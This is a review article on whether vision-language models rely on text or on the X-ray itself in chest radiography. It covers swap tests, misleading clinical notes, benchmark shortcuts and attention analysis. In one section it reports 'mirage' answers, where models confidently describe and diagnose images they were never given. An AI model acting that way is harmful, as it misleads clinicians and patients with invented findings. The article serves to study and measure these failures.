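An August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83% on the matching pairs, 18% with the swapped text, and 82% with the swapped X-ray. In the last test, an answer counted as correct if it matched the original label, which only the text still supported, so replacing the X-ray hardly changed GPT-5's answers.

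Restrepo and colleagues conclude that text dominates the models' decisions. We can check this for GPT-5 using its accuracy with a single source, which was 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. A model that always followed the text would be right only when it misread the swapped text, because that text points to the opposite answer. If it misread the swapped text as often as the original, it would be right 17% of the time. We can calculate the scores of a model that always followed the image in the same way.

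| | Text swapped | X-ray swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 82% |
| A model that always follows the text | 17% | 83% |
| A model that always follows the image | 67% | 33% |

GPT-5 scored within a point of the text follower in both tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern, with its score falling from 83% to 17% when the text was wrong.

The paper also reports a negative flip rate for each model. Its formula defines this as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the swap, but the 0.660 published for Gemini 3 Pro with swapped text must be a share of all cases. The model's accuracy fell by 66 percentage points, so at least 66 answers in every 100 cases must have gone from right to wrong. Only 83 in every 100 were right to begin with, so the model lost about 80% of its correct answers.

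The same group had defined the rate this way a year earlier in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced the swapping method and tested it on six open models, two of them trained on medical data. The tests used 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 images of the back of the eye, which the models checked for glaucoma. On the chest X-rays, Qwen2-VL's flip rate with swapped text was above 0.75. Since this is a share of all cases, the model must have got fewer than a quarter of them right after the swap.

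In that earlier experiment, the swapped text also made some models wrong more often when they were more confident. A model that follows text would show this pattern even if its confidence were sensible, because clear reports would make it most confident and would also mislead it most when they came from the wrong patient.

### Whether the text deserved to win

The text was a better guide than the image for these patients, so the fact that GPT-5 almost always followed it does not prove that GPT-5 gave it too much weight. If the mistakes GPT-5 made from text were unrelated to those it made from images, its text-only and image-only answers would disagree on about 39% of ordinary cases, and the text-only answer would be right in about 71% of those. Someone who knew only these two yes-or-no answers would do best to follow the text every time, and would score 83%, the same as GPT-5 scored with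 both the text and the image.

A few mixed-up records would not change this. If a share *m* of the texts came from patients with the opposite label, a model that always followed the text would score:

accuracy = 0.83 × (1 − m) + 0.17 × m

This stays above the 67% available from the image until *m* reaches about 24%. Attaching notes from a patient with the opposite diagnosis to a quarter of X-rays would be a serious failure in a hospital's record-keeping. In the swap test, every text was wrong, and GPT-5 could detect this only from the X-ray, which it did not read very well.

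GPT-5 can still be faulted, because some X-rays are much easier to read than others. Its 67% could come from recognizing 34% of the X-rays with certainty and guessing on the rest. A reader who trusted the image only in those clear cases would score at least 34% after the text swap, but GPT-5 scored 18%. Real confidence comes in degrees, so the 34% is only a rough guide. But a reader that weighed each source by its clarity should sometimes let a clear X-ray outweigh a vague note, and so do a little better with both sources than with the text alone. GPT-5 did no better, so it seems to have made poor use of the image, although on correctly matched records it did no worse than with the text alone.

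Following the text every time can work very well. *CheXFuse* (2026) describes a system that classifies chest X-rays using both the image and a masked version of the accompanying text, and compares it with versions that use only one source. In 38 test cases, the image-only and text-only versions disagreed in all three training runs. The text-only version was right in 37 of them, and the combined system gave the same answer as the text-only version in all 38, so it made one mistake. The combined system would probably score very poorly on a swap test.

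### An answer key made from text

Text has an advantage in MIMIC-CXR that it would not have on a hospital ward. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* that software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. It used the impression section where there was one and usually the findings section otherwise. A radiologist checked the software on 687 reports, but compared its labels with the wording of the reports, not with the X-rays.

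Restrepo and colleagues treat the X-ray as the primary evidence and the report as a later interpretation that may contain errors. But if a report is wrong about an X-ray, the label extracted from it is probably wrong too. Scoring against that label then favors a model that repeats the report over one that reads the X-ray correctly.

How much this matters depends on which text the models received, but the 2026 paper calls that text both a "clinical history" and a "report". A doctor writes the history before anyone interprets the X-ray, whereas the report contains the radiologist's conclusions. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, measured the difference on another collection of chest X-rays, also with labels extracted from reports. They trained small classifiers to detect five findings and tested them on 1,349 examinations.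 The scores are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over the findings.

| What the classifier received | Score |
|---|---|
| Two X-ray images | 0.694 |
| The stated reason for the examination | 0.749 |
| Both of these | 0.780 |
| The full report | 0.979 |
| The full report and two images | 0.953 |

The report's score is so high because the labels were taken from the report. Deleting the names of the findings, along with synonyms and descriptive phrases, lowered the score only to 0.973. Adding the images to the report made the classifier worse, but given the source of the labels, this does not show that X-rays hinder diagnosis.

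The stated reason for the examination is fairer evidence, because the doctor writes it before the radiologist reads the film, and it still outperformed the images. However, Shahid and Iqbal used an image network trained on everyday photographs and did not adapt it to X-rays, so a better network might reverse the result. The labels may also favour the stated reason, because the radiologist who wrote the report had presumably read that reason. Test and his co-authors raised the same objection to the older experiments on people.

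GPT-5's 83% from text alone is lower than one would expect, perhaps because the texts left out part of the radiologist's conclusions or because the labels were poor. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some evidence for poor labels. Two experts reviewed 120 cases from MIMIC-CXR, and one disagreed with the label in 58 cases and the other in 49. Many of the disagreements arose because the labeling software had misread the report, for example by missing a negation. The sample was small and chosen to cover a range of findings, so the error rate in the whole collection may be quite different.

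Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of a model that reads X-rays well, so GPT-5's 67% accuracy from the image may understate its ability. High accuracy on such labels also doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that a medical model given no image outscored two that were given one.

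### Old reports about knees and brains

Restrepo and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant history could mislead the models. This time they kept the correct text and X-ray and added up to five old reports before them. GPT-5 wrote these reports, which covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. The old reports were all normal if the current chest X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. Each was dated three to twelve months before the current examination.

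The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. Only some of the six open models can fit the paper's summary, which describes the models as "heavily influenced by irrelevant reports".

So the two commercial models did not follow just any medical text in the prompt. They seem to have distinguished a current note about the chest from an old one about the knee. Similarly, most models in *Words or Vision* were less affected by a passage about a Kentucky politician than by a false description of the photograph. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the current text was correct and a model could answer from it alone, ignoring both the old reports and the X-ray.

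The earlier chest X-ray report does not really belong with the irrelevant reports. A heart that was enlarged six months ago is probably still enlarged, which is why radiologists compare new films with old ones. A model that gave the old report a little weight would not necessarily be wrong.

### Notes rewritten to name another finding

The swap test counts every wrong answer against the model, including errors it would have made from the image alone. *MC-CXR*, the experiment by Lee, Kim and Choi that pairs reliable with misleading context, excludes those cases. It first tests each model on the X-rays without any context, then evaluates only the cases that model got right.

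The 240 cases also came from MIMIC-CXR, but a radiologist on the team checked every label and changed 26 of them, so the reference answers depend less on software than those in Restrepo's experiments. The study tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as of May 2026. Each model chose one of 12 lettered labels, made up of 11 abnormalities and "No Finding".

For each X-ray, the radiologist chose a plausible but wrong finding and rewrote three documents to suggest it: the clinical indication (the reason for the examination), the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note about the current one. The radiologist kept other details, such as the side of the body and the severity, the same. For example, an X-ray showing pleural effusion on the left might come with a note describing atelectasis on the left.

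The misleading items also included two kinds of image, an earlier X-ray from a different patient who had the suggested finding and the current X-ray with an arrow pointing away from the real abnormality. Each misleading item had a reliable counterpart, such as the patient's own earlier X-ray or a note based on the actual report.

Besides the switch-to-wrong rate, Lee and colleagues used a second measure:

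context-aligned error rate = switched answers that match the suggested finding / all switched answers

The context-aligned error rate helps distinguish errors caused by the note from other errors. A model that changes its answer from "pleural effusion" to "atelectasis" after reading a note about atelectasis has probably followed the note, but if it answers "fracture", the error has another cause. The figures are averages over the ten models.

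| Context | Switched with reliable version | Switched with misleading version | Misled answers that matched the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

False preliminary notes changed 78.1% of the correct answers, and 85.3% of the changed answers matched the finding the note suggested. Multiplying the two averages gives a text override rate of about 67% among the correct answers.

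As the column for reliable context shows, even true clinical indications flipped 31.3% of correct answers. False ones flipped 45.6%, only about 14 points more. Some of the switching with true documents may be reasonable, because the indications and earlier reports were mostly authentic hospital documents, and nobody had checked that they matched the finding on the X-ray. For example, a patient whose last report described a collapsed lung may have come back with a different problem.

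### Answers that were right by luck

Much of the remaining instability probably comes from the models' poor reading of the X-rays. Image-only accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%. With 12 labels, random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, so the weakest model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, did no better than chance. Its switch-to-wrong rate is based on the 20 cases it got right from the image alone, all of which could be lucky guesses. Even the best model, Nvidia's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, got only 86 right.

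GPT-5.5 got 73 X-rays right, about 15 of them by luck, according to the same estimate used for GPT-4V Turbo's quiz answers. But luck cannot explain why its errors matched the suggested finding 85% of the time. If the model were only replacing one guess with another, wrong one, they would match about one time in eleven.

The labels add to the difficulty because several overlap. Pneumonia usually shows up as a consolidation, which is a kind of lung opacity. A model could not answer "unsure" or name two findings the way a radiologist would in a report. The open models had to reply with the letter immediately, and the commercial ones ran with minimal reasoning. A second radiologist audited 51 cases and confirmed the correct label in 43. They found the wrong label clearly plausible in only 31, though they agreed in all 51 that the rewritten indication and earlier report implied the wrong label.

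The notes look more helpful across all 240 cases than across only the correct ones. The models averaged about 24% from the image alone, 66.2% with the reliable note and 9.3% with the false one. By the calculation used earlier for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, having a note would improve their average accuracy as long as more than about one note in four was reliable. This overstates the notes' value somewhat, because the reliable ones came from the radiologist's final report and so contained the answer by design. Real preliminary notes are presumably less accurate. Still, a model that names the right finding on only a quarter of X-rays would lose a lot of accuracy by distrusting notes.

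| Models | Image alone | With the false note |
|---|---|---|
| General open models | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Medical models | 33.8% | 16.3% |
| Commercial models | 26.7% | 11.0% |

The medical models lost the most accuracy (17.5 percentage points), and Lee and colleagues conclude that medical training does not protect against misleading text. But these models also started with the highest image-only accuracy. They kept about 48% of it, while the commercial models kept 41% of theirs and the general open models kept 31%, so medical training may have helped a little. With only two medical models, the difference could also be chance.

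### Why misleading images pulled less

Among all the switched answers that followed misleading text, 713 of 956 (74.6%) matched the suggested finding, compared with 78 of 443 (17.6%) for misleading images. Misleading images often made the models abandon a correct answer, but seldom for the one the researchers intended. The gap was in the same direction for every model, and it remained when the preliminary notes were excluded, which lowered the figure for text to 65.3%.

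Lee and colleagues describe this as a stronger influence from text, but acknowledge that the images may have been weaker cues. The false text named or described the suggested finding, whereas an arrow pointing at healthy lung doesn't specify one. There is therefore little reason to expect the arrow to lead a model to one particular wrong label.

Another patient's X-ray shows the suggested finding, but the model has to recognize it. On average, the models recognized the finding in the current X-ray only about 24% of the time. If they read the other patient's X-ray equally badly, even a model that took its answer entirely from that X-ray would name the suggested finding only about a quarter of the time. The observed rate of 18.0% is not far below that. A fair comparison would use X-rays in which the models could identify the suggested finding as reliably as they could in the text, but Lee and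 colleagues did not test for this.

An image can also steer a model towards a specific error. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three frontier models on synthetic medical images. Adding a chest X-ray to a clinical photograph made the models more likely to report abnormalities that were not in the photograph but fitted the diagnosis suggested by the X-ray. Similarly, the findings GPT-4V reported when explaining the car-crash X-ray changed to fit a suggestion, though that suggestion came from a colleague rather than a picture. The result makes it less likely that a special deference to words fully explains these errors, but *Trick-or-Treat* did not compare the influence of an image with that of equally clear text.

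### Telling the model what to do about a conflict

Restrepo and colleagues prompted the models to give the image priority over the report, but this made no meaningful difference. A small pilot in the appendix of *MC-CXR* suggests that the exact instruction matters. Lee and colleagues took the 73 cases that GPT-5.5 had got right from the image and reran them with false earlier reports and false notes, under three different instructions. The table gives the share of the 73 answers that became wrong.

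| Instruction | False earlier report | False preliminary note |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| The current image is the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image when the context disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

Calling the image the primary evidence had no clear effect, much like the prompt in Restrepo's experiment. Telling GPT-5.5 what to do when the text and image conflicted cut the number of switched answers from 40 to 27 with the false report and from 56 to 30 with the false note. Those drops are too large to be ordinary variation between runs, since 5 answers with the false report and 8 with the false note changed when Lee and colleagues repeated the direct instruction.

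One possible reason is that a model can prioritize the image and still find no contradiction between a hazy X-ray and a note about pneumonia. The conflict instruction prompts it to look for one. This would help only when the model can read the X-ray well enough to notice the disagreement, which may be why false notes made GPT-5.5 get four in ten of its previously correct answers wrong even with this instruction.

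The pilot tested only GPT-5.5 and did not retest it with reliable notes, so the model may just have started to ignore all notes. Across the ten models, a reliable note raised accuracy by about 42 points, so a prompt that made a model ignore notes could easily lose more correct answers than it gained.

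## Models and radiologists when the X-ray is swapped or removed

When Restrepo's team replaced the X-ray but kept the text, GPT-5's answers hardly changed, because it could still get them from the text. Lotfinia and colleagues left out the notes and histories to see whether models follow the image when the only text is a short question. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. 1,852 were about a named finding, such as "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", and the rest were about whether a sentence from a report described the image.

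Five of the eight systems tested were vision-language models. For comparison, two language models got only the question, and a small classifier built on the RAD-DINO image encoder got only the image. All eight are open models, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

### One question and nine images

Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the model correctly answers yes. Lotfinia and colleagues then repeat the question with eight other images.

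| New image | Answer from a reader who relies on the image |
|---|---|
| Another patient with pneumonia | Yes |
| Another patient without pneumonia | No |
| The original, with a black rectangle over the pneumonia | No, unless other signs remain visible |
| The original, with an equal rectangle in a far corner, or in a matching position such as the other lung | Yes |
| No image, random noise or a photograph of a cat | None, because there is no X-ray to read |

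The two swaps provide the main measure. A model that always says yes keeps all of its correct answers when the new patient also has pneumonia, but also when the new patient doesn't. A model that changes its answers at random changes them equally often in both cases. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

swap premium = share changed by an opposite-label swap − share changed by a same-label swap

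For Google's MedGemma 1.5, the premium is 53.5% − 23.9%, or 29.6 points. A premium of zero means the model's answers don't follow what the X-ray shows. If the answers do follow it, covering the pneumonia with a rectangle should also change more of them than covering something else.

### Four systems that used the image, but poorly

All the figures below are shares of answers that were correct with the original X-ray.

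| System | Kept after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Changed when the finding was covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 77.7% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 76.1% | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 74.3% | 48.4% | 17.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 86.4% | 15.0% | too few cases |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every answer from LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model from Microsoft, was yes, whatever the image. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted copy of the model and did not compare it with the original software, so the conversion may be partly responsible. Mistral Small 4 answered no to most questions, and its answers changed about as often when the X-ray was swapped for one with the same label as when it was swapped for one with the opposite label.

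The other four systems used the image but kept about half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. An unchanged answer is wrong for the new X-ray, but the system may have misread that X-ray rather than ignored it. Each question came with one replacement of each kind, so the premium also shows how well the systems read the replacements. They got between 61% and 71% right, where guessing would get 50%.

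The name of the finding also strongly influenced the answers. On pneumonia and consolidation, the four systems changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. On atelectasis, three of the four changed fewer than 6%, which would be expected if they nearly always answered yes when they saw the word "atelectasis".

The rectangle test is harder to interpret. RAD-DINO's only input is the image, yet covering the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It must have used something else in the X-ray, perhaps signs outside the rectangle or features that tend to accompany the disease, so a low percentage doesn't show that a system ignores the image. The rectangles were also imprecise. Two radiologists checked 120 of them. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

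The systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the covered region than in other correct answers. Gemma 4's average confidence was 97.9% for answers that changed when the rectangle covered the finding and 99.7% for those that didn't. This is partly expected because answers that only narrowly beat the alternatives are the easiest to change. Still, a doctor can't use high confidence as a sign that the model relied on the right part of the X-ray.

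### How a model without the image scored 55.3%

A 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, one of two language models given only the questions, answered 55.3% of them correctly. That was more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) or Mistral Small 4 (46.6%), both of which also had the images.

The score is less impressive than it sounds, because answering no every time would have scored 52.0%. The score also leaves out 251 questions that the model declined to answer, and counting those as wrong lowers it to 49.8%.

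But the model scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was present, about 4.5 points above Gemma 4. These questions favored it because it answered yes to 93% of all questions that named a finding, and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on this part of the test.

This strategy fails when the same question is asked about X-rays with and without the finding. The average of sensitivity and specificity gives both kinds of X-ray equal weight. By that measure, the text-only model scored 49.4% on the questions that named a finding, and the four systems that used the image scored between 62.3% and 68.5%. Accuracy can therefore be good evidence that a model uses the image, but only if the benchmark asks each question about X-rays with opposite answers.

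### Radiologists reading the same X-rays

Three radiologists on the research team also answered the questions: Sebastian Ziegelmayer (six years of experience), Lisa Adams (ten years) and Tri-Thien Nguyen (eight years). Adams and Nguyen read the main set of 200 X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without it. They did not see the labels, the models' answers or each other's answers.

The two radiologists, Nguyen and Adams, got 86% and 82% right, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Every system was significantly less accurate than both radiologists, by 13 to 36 percentage points compared with Nguyen and 9 to 32 compared with Adams. The gap was smallest for RAD-DINO, which is not a vision-language model, and largest for the text-only MedGemma. The vision-language models that used an image (Gemma 4, MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL) trailed Nguyen by 14.5 to 21 points and Adams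 by 10.5 to 17.

Most of the gap came from false alarms. The four systems that used the image had sensitivities between 73% and 95%, a range that includes both radiologists (86% and 90%). But the systems reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the X-rays without it, compared with 14% for Nguyen and 26% for Adams. The radiologists had the advantage of higher-resolution images (512 by 512 pixels, versus 224 by 224 for the systems).

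The radiologists never read swapped X-rays, but their scores allow an estimate of how they would have responded. On these 200 X-rays, MedGemma 1.5 correctly answered 83 of the 100 with the finding and 60 of the 100 without it. If it read each X-ray independently, swapping in one with the opposite label would change 60% of its 83 correct yes answers and 83% of its 60 correct no answers, or about 70% overall. The same calculation gives 86% for Nguyen and 81% for Adams. By this estimate, even good readers would keep some answers they should change, and MedGemma 1.5 would do better here than its 53.5% on the larger set.

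Adams and Nguyen reread the 100 X-rays with the finding in separate sessions, this time with rectangles on the images. Lotfinia and colleagues told them to give their best judgment from the rest of the image if a rectangle hid the region they needed.

| Reader | Changed when the finding was covered | Kept when a corner was covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | 38.4% | 95.3% |
| Adams | 13.3% | 100% |
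| Gemma 4, MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL | 20.5–27.7% | 94.5–95.2% |

The three models' rates fell between those of the two radiologists. On X-rays that both radiologists had originally read correctly, the models' rates did not differ significantly from Nguyen's but were 15 to 20 points higher than Adams's. When the rectangle covered a corner, the models did not differ significantly from either radiologist. Only Nguyen read X-rays with a rectangle in the matching position, and the models' rates did not differ significantly from Nguyen's there.

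This test is probably a weak measure of dependence on the marked region, since the models' results were similar to the radiologists' even though the models are much less accurate. Adams may have changed few answers because she could infer the finding from signs that remained visible, as a good radiologist would. On the 50 X-rays where Nguyen judged that the rectangle covered the main location, Nguyen's rate rose to 62.2% and Adams's to 24.4%, while the models' rates were between 18.9% and 35.9%. Selecting X-rays this way somewhat favours Nguyen, because the rectangles Nguyen considers accurate are those that hide what Nguyen was looking at.

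All three radiologists also read a second set of 80 X-rays, chosen to include many that the models had got wrong. Ziegelmayer scored 81.3%, Nguyen 73.8% and Adams 58.8%. LLaVA-Med-7B (100%), RAD-DINO (93.8%) and the text-only MedGemma (83.8%), which couldn't see the X-rays, all scored higher than the radiologists. But the finding was present in all 80 X-rays, so a system could score well just by tending to say yes, and LLaVA-Med-7B said yes every time. The higher scores therefore don't show that these systems read X-rays better than the radiologists.

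### Descriptions of images that do not exist

With no image attached, Gemma 4 declined every question that named a finding. Given the photograph of a cat, it usually replied that it couldn't answer "because there is no chest". In 30.5% of cases without an image, Qwen3-VL still answered that the finding was present.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as an answer in which a model describes an image it never received and expresses no doubt. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time when given the extra instructions that benchmark tests often include.

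Models can give very detailed answers about missing images. Gemini 3 Pro, asked about a missing brain scan, described a bright area in the left half of the brain and diagnosed a large stroke. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image, without attaching any images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common replies, but diseases, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, together outnumbered them. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which made the test harder. Software could still produce a similar prompt if it counted the attachments before an upload failed.

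### High scores without images

Models can also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four commercial models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

Those percentages overstate how much the models can work out from text, because they include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without them, keeping 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept about half of its accuracy above that level. The questions may also include a case description, which a model can legitimately use.

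The most extreme result came from a text-only model with just three billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading vision-language model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, which the radiologists had not been trained on. For instance, if software writes the wrong options, they may differ in style from the right ones. The result shows that a model can top this benchmark without using the X-rays, but not that the other models got their scores that way.

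Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found a similar weakness in the *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20.0%, while its score with them rose to 90.9%. The original options must therefore have provided clues, or helped GPT-5 recall questions from its training.

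A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use one when it's available. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, for example, did almost as well on Zhou and colleagues' quiz questions with only the text or only the images as it did with both. Removing an image shows whether the model needs it to answer correctly. Swapping it is more informative because the new image supports a different answer. In 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option. GPT-5 chose the option that matched the image 83.3% of the time with the original images and 51.7% with the replacements. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

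Asadi and colleagues propose a method, B-Clean, that removes every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. It left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8%. This is strong evidence that the models use images, since neither had answered any of those questions correctly without one. On MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, they scored 15.4% and 23.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

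The wording of the prompt also affects the text-only baseline. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and told it to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image exists, though the explicit prompt may just make it more cautious. In either case, a baseline that asks the model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

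### Diagnoses that follow the patient's age, sex and race

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images that he never attached. The prompts gave only a short description of the patient, and changing it systematically changed the diagnosis.

Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response about a mole on a 65-year-old white man. For a 32-year-old Black woman's chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and wrote that it suspected this "based on demographics and classic pattern". GPT-5.4 also tended to name sarcoidosis for young Black patients.

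Age, sex and race can legitimately change the prior probability of a disease. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than white Americans, and melanoma is more common among white people. But without an image, a model has only the prior probability, and most young Black women who have a chest X-ray don't have sarcoidosis. The models seem to name the disease most typical of the description instead of the most likely result. If the diagnosis appeared to come from an X-ray, a doctor who already knows the patient's age and race would also count them twice.

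Some answers were harder to classify because their text included a statement that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. Asadi and colleagues would not count these as mirages, because their test only checks whether the response mentions the missing image or expresses doubt. A hospital system that stored only the diagnosis field would lose the warning that there was no image.

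Training can make models decline more often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a two-stage method that reduced mirages on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, across 15 training runs on ten models. It eliminated mirages on blank images, and those that remained occurred with wrong images of the right general kind, such as an unrelated scan, which are harder to recognize as wrong. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images.

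### A missing image and an overruled one

A mirage and a text override both produce an answer that the image doesn't support, but they are different errors. In a mirage, the model is given no image but claims to have seen something. The error is that claim rather than the reliance on text, since there is no image to weigh the text against. In an override, the model can read the image but gives the text more weight.

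A model that often declines to answer without an image can still be misled by text when it has one. GPT-4V Turbo often refused to answer short quiz questions when Buckley et al. withheld the image. But it usually adopted a colleague's wrong suggestion about images it had already diagnosed correctly.

Mirages and overrides also call for different tests. A mirage is easy to demonstrate because the experimenter knows there was no image to describe. When an image is present, *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the response alone can't reveal whether the model relied on it, so researchers compare the answers with and without the image. Even then, two identical answers are ambiguous, because the X-ray may have confirmed what the text suggested. To show an override, researchers need an answer that is correct with the image alone but changes to the specific wrong answer in the text when the text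 is added, as in the experiment by Lee, Kim and Choi. The swaps by Lotfinia and colleagues can't show an override, because their questions named a finding but made no claim about whether it was present.

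## What inside the model makes it follow the text

Researchers have proposed several explanations for text overrides. A model may have trained on too few images, or it may give too little attention to the tokens that represent the image. Its attention mechanism developed on words and may match image tokens poorly. The model may also follow the text because the text is stronger evidence than the image, or because it has learned to agree with people. More than one of these explanations could be true. Testing them usually requires access to a model's internal calculations, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models and may not apply to commercial ones.

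### More text than images in training

Developers usually build a vision-language model from a language model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Deng and colleagues suggest that this imbalance between text and image training may explain why models trust text too much, and they support this with a theorem.

Suppose a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples that combine text with images. Its loss measures how wrong its answers are. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss on new text-only examples is, with high probability, no more than roughly

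text approximation error + M/(N + M) × cross-modal error + sampling error

For new examples with images, the limit is roughly

image approximation error + N/(N + M) × cross-modal error + sampling error

The approximation error is the lowest loss that any model of this design could reach on that kind of example. The cross-modal error is the largest possible gap between such a model's losses on the two kinds of example. The sampling error shrinks as the training set grows. With nine times as much text as multimodal data, the cross-modal error has a weight of 0.1 in the limit for text and 0.9 in the limit for images.

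These are upper limits, so a higher limit does not mean a higher loss. A higher loss on images also wouldn't prove that a model follows the text when text and image conflict, because the theorem covers each kind of example separately and includes no such conflicts. The proof uses nothing specific to images, so it would apply to any two kinds of training data. It also assumes that the model trains on all the examples together, whereas most developers train on text first. Deng and colleagues claim only that the imbalance "potentially" makes models favour text.

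A model that answers less accurately from images than from text could plausibly also favor text when the two conflict. A model with little practice on images may read them less confidently, and models tend to follow the source they are more confident in. But the three models for which Deng and colleagues report text-only accuracy don't fit this explanation well. Claude Sonnet answered 84.4% of the photograph questions correctly from a true description and 66.9% from the photograph, a gap of 17.5 points, compared with about 12 to 13 points for Molmo-7B-D and GPT-4o. Yet Claude Sonnet followed false descriptions the least of all ten models, and Molmo-7B-D's text preference ratio was six times as high.

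The imbalance also can't explain why Phi-3.5 relied more on text that came before the image, because reordering a prompt doesn't change the training data. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning on 1,000 examples worked so well either. If a model had trained on nine million text examples and one million with images, adding those 1,000 would lower the share of text examples, N/(N + M), only from 0.9 to 0.8999. The content of the examples, some of which showed that text can be false, presumably mattered far more than their number.

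### Attention to image tokens

A language model passes information between tokens through attention. It computes a query for the token receiving information and a key for each token that can supply it. The better a key matches the query, the larger that token's share of the attention, and the shares add up to 1. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured how models divide their attention between text and five other kinds of input: images, video, audio, time series and graphs (networks of linked points). They used two measures:

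modality dominance index = average attention per text token / average attention per non-text token

attention efficiency index = text's share of the attention / text's share of the tokens

On the MMMU-Pro benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input averaged about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens. In the model's last two layers, the text made up 3% of the tokens and received 46% of the attention, for an efficiency index of 14. The dominance index was 33. These numbers don't necessarily mean the model neglected the image, which still received 54% of the attention. Neighbouring patches of an image often contain nearly the same information, so there is no obvious reason each should get as much attention as a word.

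Both measures depend heavily on how many tokens the developers use for an image. Wu and colleagues showed this by giving three models extra copies of the same non-text tokens. The table gives the dominance index in the last two layers.

| Input | Original tokens | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Audio | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Graph | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The researchers conclude that redundant tokens dilute attention. But if a model divided its attention between text and audio as before, ten copies would raise the index tenfold, because the same total attention would be spread over ten times as many tokens. The index rose by less than that in all three cases, which implies that the copied inputs received a larger total share of attention than the originals had.

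Low attention per token doesn't show low influence either. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by LLaVA-1.5-7B's dominance index and compared the model's accuracy with and without the image. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% in the fifth of questions where text dominated most, and raised it from 15% to 20% in the fifth where text dominated least. They interpret this as the model underusing images exactly when it needs them. The result is at least as good evidence that the index is a poor guide to what the model uses, because the image made the most difference where attention to it looked weakest. All the percentages are multiples of five, so the groups may have been as small as 20 questions.

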